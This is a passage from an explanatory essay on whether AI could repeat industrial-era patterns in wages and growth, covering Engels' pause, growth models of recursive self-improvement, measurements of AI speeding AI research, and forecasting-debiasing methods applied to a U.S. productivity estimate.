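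Steam was only part of the Industrial Revolution. Inventors developed the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. Even with all the period's inventions included, total factor productivity grew by only about 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831. Crafts's figures all exclude wider benefits, such as those from factories clustering in cities, though he thinks these too came mostly after 1850.

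### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the decades when output per worker rose and wages hardly did after Engels. According to the figures most widely used when Allen wrote, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

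Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. New machinery raised the demand for capital, which was scarce in Britain, so profits rose. Capitalists invested part of those profits. After several decades, the stock of capital had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise with output. Other historians have blamed bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen replies that his model reproduces the history well without them.

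The wage figures are disputed. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the rise in output per worker as 39% instead of 46%, and also listed competing estimates for wages:

| Wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

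Clark's figures show no pause. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds them convincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's figures either.

Crafts's main objection concerns prices. Suppose a mill pays a spinner ten shillings a week for years, while the price of yarn halves and the price of bread stays the same. Her wage buys no more bread than before, but it now costs the mill twice as much yarn. Her standard of living has stalled, even though her employer is not keeping a larger share of what she produces. Something similar happened across Britain because its manufactured exports became cheaper much faster than the things workers bought.

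Crafts calculated labour's share of national income by comparing wages with the prices of what Britain produced. By this measure, labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4%. Profits also took a growing share, but at the expense of landowners.

Population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that population growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the earlier economy, so even a small rise was a good result. In a later study, *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021), Allen still describes the average real wage as flat between 1770 and 1840. Crafts and Allen broadly agree that workers' purchasing power grew slowly, but disagree about whether capitalists gained at workers' expense.

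AI would repeat the pause Allen describes only if firms' demand for chips and data centres grew faster than the savings available to pay for them, so that the owners collected most of the gains. The pause would end only if firms still needed more workers once they had enough machines. If Crafts is right, wages could also lag because AI made software and design much cheaper without lowering rents or food prices. Workers who spent most of their pay on rent and food would then gain little. Most rich countries today don't have the fast population growth that held British wages down.

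An average can also hide great hardship. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, the economic historian Niall Kishtainy (2025) describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked 18 hours a day as machines drove down their pay. AI could ruin an occupation in the same way even if labour's share of national income never fell.

### A change in the growth rate

Growth itself sped up during industrialisation. Allen's 2009 figures for Britain are:

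| Period | Growth of output per worker, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 |
| 1800–30 | 0.63 |
| 1830–60 | 1.12 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 |

At the first rate, output per worker doubles in about 270 years, and at the third in about 60. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the trend of the previous forty years would have expected output per worker to rise 17% by 1860, but it rose about 69%. Growth in total output, which also depends on population, increased from 0.6% a year in 1760–80 to 2.4% in 1831–73.

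This shows that a growth rate can change, and that extending an old trend can miss the change. It doesn't show that AI will cause another. The increase also took about seventy years, so someone who expects AI to bring a sudden jump needs an argument that the British record can't supply. Economists have one, which starts from the ordinary relationship between output and its inputs:

$$Y=A\,K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$$

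Here *Y* is output, *K* is machines and other capital, *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the machines raises output by only 32%, because each worker has more machines but no more hours in which to use them. Growth from adding machines alone therefore fades, and lasting growth in output per worker has to come from better technology.

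Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Labour no longer limits production, and the equation becomes

$$Y=A\,K$$

Doubling the machines now doubles output. If people save a share *s* of output to build machines, and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate *sA* − *d*, where *A* is annual output divided by the capital stock. For example, if *A* is a third, people save 25% of output and machines wear out at 5% a year, growth is 3.3%. This growth continues without any new inventions, but it isn't explosive. If the machines were twice as productive, growth would be 11.7%.

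Much faster growth requires machines that also produce ideas. Let $\dot A$ be the yearly improvement in technology, and suppose that it depends on the technology already achieved:

$$\dot A=c\,A^{E}$$

The growth rate of technology is then $cA^{E-1}$, which rises as technology improves if *E* is above 1 and falls if *E* is below 1. Suppose technology starts out growing by 10% a year.

| *E* | Growth rate after technology has doubled ten times |
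|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 40% |

With *E* at 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after 50 years. Nothing real can do that, so a limit the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy, would have to slow growth long before then.

*E* combines two effects. Existing knowledge affects how hard the next discovery is, and better AI adds to research effort. If the first effect alone gave an *E* of 0.6, the second would have to add more than 0.4 for growth to accelerate. Some people call the second effect recursive self-improvement, because AI helps to build better AI.

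### Slow tasks and scarcer ideas

A task that AI can't speed up may limit overall progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI system that depends on two algorithms. Suppose each algorithm accounts for half of the computing cost and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55% of what it was. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5%, and no further improvement to that algorithm can bring the total below 50%. AI research would speed up and then slow down, until AI could improve the other algorithm too.

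The same limit applies to the whole economy, much of which consists of physical work. Kishtainy mentions cooking eggs, cutting hair and comforting toddlers. He also reports that the economist William Nordhaus tested the conditions for an economic "singularity", a period of ever-faster growth, and found that most were far from being met. Nordhaus's tests predate today's AI systems, though, so they are better evidence about the economy of a few years ago than about its future.

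Ideas also tend to become harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, research on industries from farming to semiconductors puts the first part of *E* well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI research may face a similar problem. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly and leave the high ones to people, so a burst of easy discoveries is weak evidence of how many will follow.

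However, a laboratory can add AI systems that do research much faster than a country can train human researchers. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, reports that the world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. It argues that the outcome depends on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns. If AI raised output or revenue enough to pay for more chips, the extra computing power would become part of the feedback loop. Otherwise, progress would slow when investors stopped increasing their spending.

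### Some tasks or most

People who think AI differs from earlier machines usually argue that those machines replaced muscles, whereas AI replaces thought. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) makes this contrast and compares AI to the invention of writing. The essay offers little evidence of how AI will affect jobs, and it concludes that AI's promise lies in complementing human thinking. So the contrast alone doesn't imply that AI will replace people. Writing, for example, took over some of the work of memory but also created a great deal of work for literate people.

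The more important question is who does the new work. Earlier machines eliminated some tasks but created others, for engineers, telephone operators and, later, software designers. Kishtainy notes that task creation became stronger from the second half of the nineteenth century and pushed up wages. If AI could learn each new task as well as a person and more cheaply, employers would give it the new work too, and new tasks would no longer push up wages.

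Horses show what could happen to workers in that case, a comparison the economist Wassily Leontief made in the early 1980s. Demand for horses grew in the first decades of steam because railways needed them to cart goods to and from stations. Then lorries and tractors took over the carting and ploughing, and the number of working horses collapsed. A lower price couldn't have saved them. If a horse costs $5 a day to feed and a tractor does the same work for $3, a farmer won't keep the horse even if it is free. An observer in 1900 would have been right that machines had always created more work for horses, but wrong to expect this to continue for the next fifty years.

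One reply is that horses were useful for little besides their strength, while people can learn thousands of occupations. This explains well why tractors didn't make people unemployable, but it becomes a weaker reply as AI becomes able to do more of those occupations. Another reply is that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote. That can affect their incomes, but not the value of their work. Someone without shares would depend on what governments chose to tax and redistribute.

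Economists also point to comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or cook five meals an hour, while a person can do only one of either. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while a person gives up only one. While machines are scarce, it makes sense for them to write the reports and for people to cook. This guarantees people some work, but not a living wage. If machines became so plentiful that one cost $1 an hour to run, it could cook a meal for 20 cents, and nobody would pay a person more than 20 cents an hour to cook.

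The comparison with horses therefore fails as long as people keep an advantage in enough valuable work, because machines can't do it cheaply or customers prefer a person. Many parents would probably pay more for a human nanny than for a capable robot. But any estimate of how many jobs this preference would protect is a guess, because customers have never had such a choice.

### AI's contribution to AI research

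One would expect a feedback loop to appear first in AI research, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell AI. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in one survey its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. However, lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and people can misjudge their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

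OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

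OpenAI's researchers also said who had thought of the main ideas behind recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the initial training said they developed ideas with the company's programming agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers in other areas still credited only people.

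Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and their condition is in effect

$$r\times e\times c>1$$

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and *c* is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

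They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1, and they estimate *c* at 6.5. One more point on the index must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual increase per point, they use the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, which they think is very likely too high. Claude gained about 16 points over the period, so the increase is about 9% per point. On this calculation, the feedback has been roughly 60% as strong as it would need to be.

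That result could easily change. If productivity only doubled, each point would add 4%. But if it quadrupled and the whole gain came from the last 8 points, each of those would add 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. They also cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and leaving research effort unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, so even the original 9% would be enough. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

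METR's newer study of Anthropic, which doesn't rely only on the company's own claims, found that the pace of progress there had nearly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. METR's finding doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because AI can double the pace of research at a company that is still buying more computers even if it can't keep accelerating research on its own.

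OpenAI's results show a much smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, though the two periods overlap and the versions of the index may differ. If both companies' figures are right, a large increase in the use of AI agents has so far led to very different increases in the speed of progress.

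Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not change the growth rate of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that most work requires. AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at messier jobs. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or about 0.5% a year. If the executives are right, AI will soon add more to productivity each year than steam did at its peak, but much less than the models of very fast growth describe.

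## Methods that reduce these errors

Telling people about a bias does not reliably reduce their errors. Davies and Roy-Stang cite one study in which operations managers made fewer errors after reading a definition and an example, and another in which people who knew about anchoring still kept their estimates too close to the anchor. Most methods supported by evidence change the steps a forecaster takes to reach an estimate.

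### Reference class forecasting

People who plan a project usually take what Kahneman and Tversky called the inside view. They think through the project's own steps and add up the time and cost, which leaves out most of what will go wrong. In 1979 the two psychologists proposed starting instead from the outside view, the record of similar projects. Reference class forecasting turns this into a procedure:

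1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Record how far each project's outcome differed from its forecast.
3. Adjust the new forecast by enough to reach an acceptable risk of being wrong.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues first put reference class forecasting into practice, on public works. Flyvbjerg (2006) wrote in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the method bypasses human biases by going directly to outcomes. Under guidance from Britain's Department for Transport, planners of a motorway estimated to cost £100 million should ask for £115 million if they accept an even chance of exceeding the budget, or £132 million if they want to cut that risk to 20%.

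Britain made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found an average overrun of 5% on 39 British transport projects approved after that date. A government review in 2002 had found 38%, but its 50 large public procurements weren't limited to transport, so the two groups aren't closely matched. Park therefore also looked at 68 American transport projects from the same years, whose planners had used computer simulations of risk instead.

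| | Aimed to finish within budget | Finished within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, with reference classes | 50% | 62% |
| United States, without | 70% | 53% |

Britain's lead over its target could be luck. If each project had a 50% chance of finishing within budget, 24 or more of the 39 would do so about one time in ten. The American shortfall is too large to be explained by luck. Both groups include only completed projects, so they leave out any that were cancelled because they went badly.

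The method corrected the average much better than it predicted individual projects. One British project cost 176% more than its budget and another cost 58% less.

A bigger budget also automatically reduces the overrun measured against it. A road that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million but only 20% over one of £115 million. The bigger budget is a better forecast if the road would have cost £138 million anyway. But if managers spend the extra money because they have it, the forecast is more accurate only because the bigger budget made the road more expensive.

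In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable but mixed results. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, reference class forecasting would have stopped some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones, with no improvement overall. Sponsors can also defeat the method by lowering their first estimate when they know officials will add to it.

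In one of the reviewed studies, the method outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. This is a serious difficulty for AI, in addition to the reference class problem of deciding which cases to use. Planners of fusion power stations face a similar difficulty because nobody has built one. One recommendation is that they use other projects of comparable novelty and complexity. That may work for construction costs, which planners record the same way for any project, but it is harder to see an equivalent for a technology's effect on a whole economy.

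### Structured analogies

When a forecaster has only a handful of past cases, the method of structured analogies may be more suitable. An expert lists past situations that resemble the new one, rates how similar each is and says how each turned out. Someone else uses a fixed rule to turn those answers into a forecast. The expert can still list cases selectively, but has less freedom to base the forecast on one case because it fits a favoured conclusion.

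Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, compared structured analogies with experts' unaided judgment on eight real conflicts. Unaided experts predicted the decisions correctly 32% of the time, little better than chance, while experts using structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

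That 60% probably overstates what the method adds. Relevant experience was not randomly assigned, and experts who had it may have understood the conflict better to begin with. But expertise alone seems to have helped little. Green's companion study of eight conflicts, *The Ombudsman*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. The gain from 32% to 46% is therefore encouraging, though it comes from only eight conflicts and still leaves more than half the forecasts wrong.

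### Training and feedback

The strongest experimental evidence comes from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers and randomly assigned some to training. The training took an hour at most and covered base rates, averaging several estimates, revising a forecast when new evidence arrives, and common biases. Everyone then gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date.

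The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a question with two possible outcomes is

$$B=2(p-o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Training in probability improved the average score by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. For a sense of scale, someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.18. A score 10% better, 0.162, is what they would have got by saying 71.5%.

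The gain is small, but the training takes only an hour, and the effect appeared in all four years. In the last year, trained forecasters also recorded which principles they used. They were most accurate when they compared the question with a class of past cases, though they may have done this mainly on questions where good comparisons were easy to find.

In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute the team's win partly to training, but also to finding talented forecasters, putting people in teams, grouping the best together and combining forecasts with new algorithms. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes the training result as especially compelling. The foundation had developers build a game to train its staff in calibration, which means being right 80% of the time when they say they are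 80% sure.

The tournaments provide less evidence about feedback, because untrained forecasters could see their scores too. Volunteers who had competed in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In a laboratory study that Davies and Roy-Stang cite, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but only about 68% of the ranges did. Feedback on their misses, along with an explanation of overconfidence, reduced the bias in later answers, but they were still far from well calibrated.

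### Doubling times and considering the opposite

Some errors need only a change in how someone presents the numbers. In the epidemic experiments, giving a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate cut the median error from 67-fold to fourfold. To convert a growth rate *g* into a doubling time, one uses

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

or, for small rates, divides 70 by the percentage. The forecaster then counts doublings instead of compounding percentages.

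This corrects the arithmetic but not the choice of growth rate. AI models' time horizons would grow 13-fold in two years at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, and nearly 300-fold at its more recent doubling time of 89 days. Two forecasters who both calculate compounding correctly can therefore differ by a factor of 22 if they choose different rates.

Considering the opposite means listing reasons why one's first answer could be wrong. To counter anchoring, people list reasons why the starting number is irrelevant to the question. For example, someone who has just heard that AI might match humans by 2050 could note that a journalist chose the date because it was round. Davies and Roy-Stang cite a 2016 experiment by Adame in which training in this technique reduced anchoring, but they don't say by how much, so the size of the benefit is less clear than for the other methods. They also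 recommend the technique for hindsight bias, which people can counter by explaining how events could have turned out differently. Written records also help with hindsight bias. People who saw a list of their earlier reasons were less inclined to think they had known the outcome all along.

Other people can sometimes supply the opposing reasons. In a repeat of the Linda experiment, 58% of participants made the conjunction error. The rate fell to 33% with small payments for correct answers, and to 17% when participants could consult two others. Collaboration did not help Green and Armstrong's experts. This may be because they had no way to prove to each other how a conflict would end, while a participant who spots the conjunction error can prove it to the others immediately.

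### What nobody has tested on AI

In their review, Davies and Roy-Stang sort remedies into those for individuals and those that organisations can build into their procedures. They suggest, for instance, that AI safety teams record the reasons for their forecasts and that staff who write policy reports give each reader the options in a different order. The remedies come from other settings, such as laboratory puzzles and project planning. Davies and Roy-Stang ran no experiment for the review, and none of the trials they cite tested whether a remedy improves judgments about AI's future. They found no remedy for some biases, including the effect of wording the same facts as gains or losses.

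Doubling times should work as well for AI as for epidemics, since the arithmetic is the same. The tournament training is less certain to carry over. The tournament's questions mostly closed within a nine-month season, and many had plenty of precedents. Infrastructure projects take longer, but they also have many precedents, since governments have built thousands of roads. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts about AI may see only three or four results in a career, which is too few to learn from.

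Davies and Roy-Stang propose testing whether mentioning a year such as 2050 pulls people's forecasts of AI towards it. That experiment could reveal anchoring, but researchers couldn't tell which group's forecasts were more accurate until the forecast event happened. They could measure accuracy much sooner by training a random half of a group and asking everyone to forecast next year's AI test scores. Even if the training improved those forecasts, it might not improve forecasts about the economy in 2040.

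### Bias as an accusation

People can also use this research to avoid answering an argument. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy can say that sceptics underestimate exponential growth and assume life will stay normal. A sceptic can reply that believers are swayed by films and want their shares to rise. Even if both accusations are true, they don't settle how fast productivity will grow.

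Suppose a reader gives AI a 20% chance of doubling productivity growth. She hears an executive predict it and raises her estimate to 40%. Then she learns that he sells AI and would have said the same whatever he knew. She should go back to 20%, because his prediction is not evidence either way. Dropping to 5% would be a mistake, because it would treat his motive as evidence that he is wrong.

Professional researchers can also allege bias or deception without enough evidence. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, one study of project costs found no optimism bias, then attributed the errors to deliberate misrepresentation without clear evidence of that either. Other critics argue that many overruns are ordinary mistakes about complicated projects, and that assuming bias can itself be a bias. To make a fair accusation, a critic must first show that the forecasts are wrong in a consistent direction,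 and should be willing to apply the same test to their own side.

### An illustration: American productivity to 2036

The following exercise applies several of these methods to estimate how fast American output per hour will grow, on average, from 2027 to 2036. It illustrates the procedure, and several inputs are assumptions. The first is that growth without AI would be 1.5% a year, slightly below the 1.75% forecast that JP Morgan used.

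Steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British growth in its first sixty years, so a forecast based on steam is 1.5%.

Electricity is harder to use as an analogy. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. If AI did the same for industries that produce a fifth of output, it would add one point to growth in the whole economy. If AI took as long as electricity did, that surge would begin in 2027, 2042 or 2058, depending on the starting date chosen, and only 2027 falls within the forecast period. If the three dates are equally likely, the expected addition is a third of a point, which gives a forecast of 1.8%.

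Information technology added about 0.7 points a year in 1974–90, the earliest period in Crafts's figures. That gives 2.2%.

| Source case | Forecast | Difference that would raise it | Difference that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1.5% | Computing gets cheaper much faster than steam power did | Many industries are redesigning their work at once, which can reduce measured output at first |
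| Electricity | 1.8% | Most firms already own the equipment they need | The surge of the 1920s also depended on rising wages and better schooling |
| Information technology | 2.2% | AI may be able to do some of the reorganising itself | AI partly replaces software whose benefits are already in the 1.5% |

The average of the three is 1.8%. Weighting the cases by similarity to AI, say 2 out of 10 for steam, 5 for electricity and 7 for information technology, raises the average to 2.0%. All three technologies succeeded, so the sample has survivorship bias. But allowing a one-in-five chance that AI adds nothing lowers the average by less than 0.1 points, because steam's early years and electricity's delayed surge already imply very little growth within ten years.

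The top of the range assumes that AI repeats the history of information technology at high speed, adding 0.7 points to annual growth for five years and 1.8 points, as in 1996–2001, for another five. Growth would then average about 2.8%. If AI instead adds nothing measurable and the assumed 1.5% was 0.3 points too high, growth would be 1.2%, the bottom of the range. Since people tend to make their ranges too narrow, the forecaster might widen this one to between 1% and 3% and give it an 80% chance. At those rates, an hour of work in 2036 would produce between 10% and 34% more than in 2026.

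She should next consider the opposite by imagining that the result fell outside the range and explaining why. Growth could exceed 3% if AI learned to do physical work cheaply or greatly accelerated research. It could fall below 1% if a financial crash cut investment for years. If either story seems to have more than a one in ten chance of happening, the range is still too narrow.

She should also write down now what would change her mind:

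- If output per hour grows by more than 2.5% a year for three years, across many industries and not just in the recovery from a recession, she raises her central estimate to 2.5%.
- If firms that have reorganised around AI pull well ahead of similar firms that only bought the tools, she gives more weight to an early surge like electricity's and raises it to about 2.1%.
- If nine in ten executives still report no effect on productivity in 2029, she lowers it to 1.6%.

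A record test score or a fall in AI share prices should move her estimate much less, because neither measures how much firms produce per hour of work.
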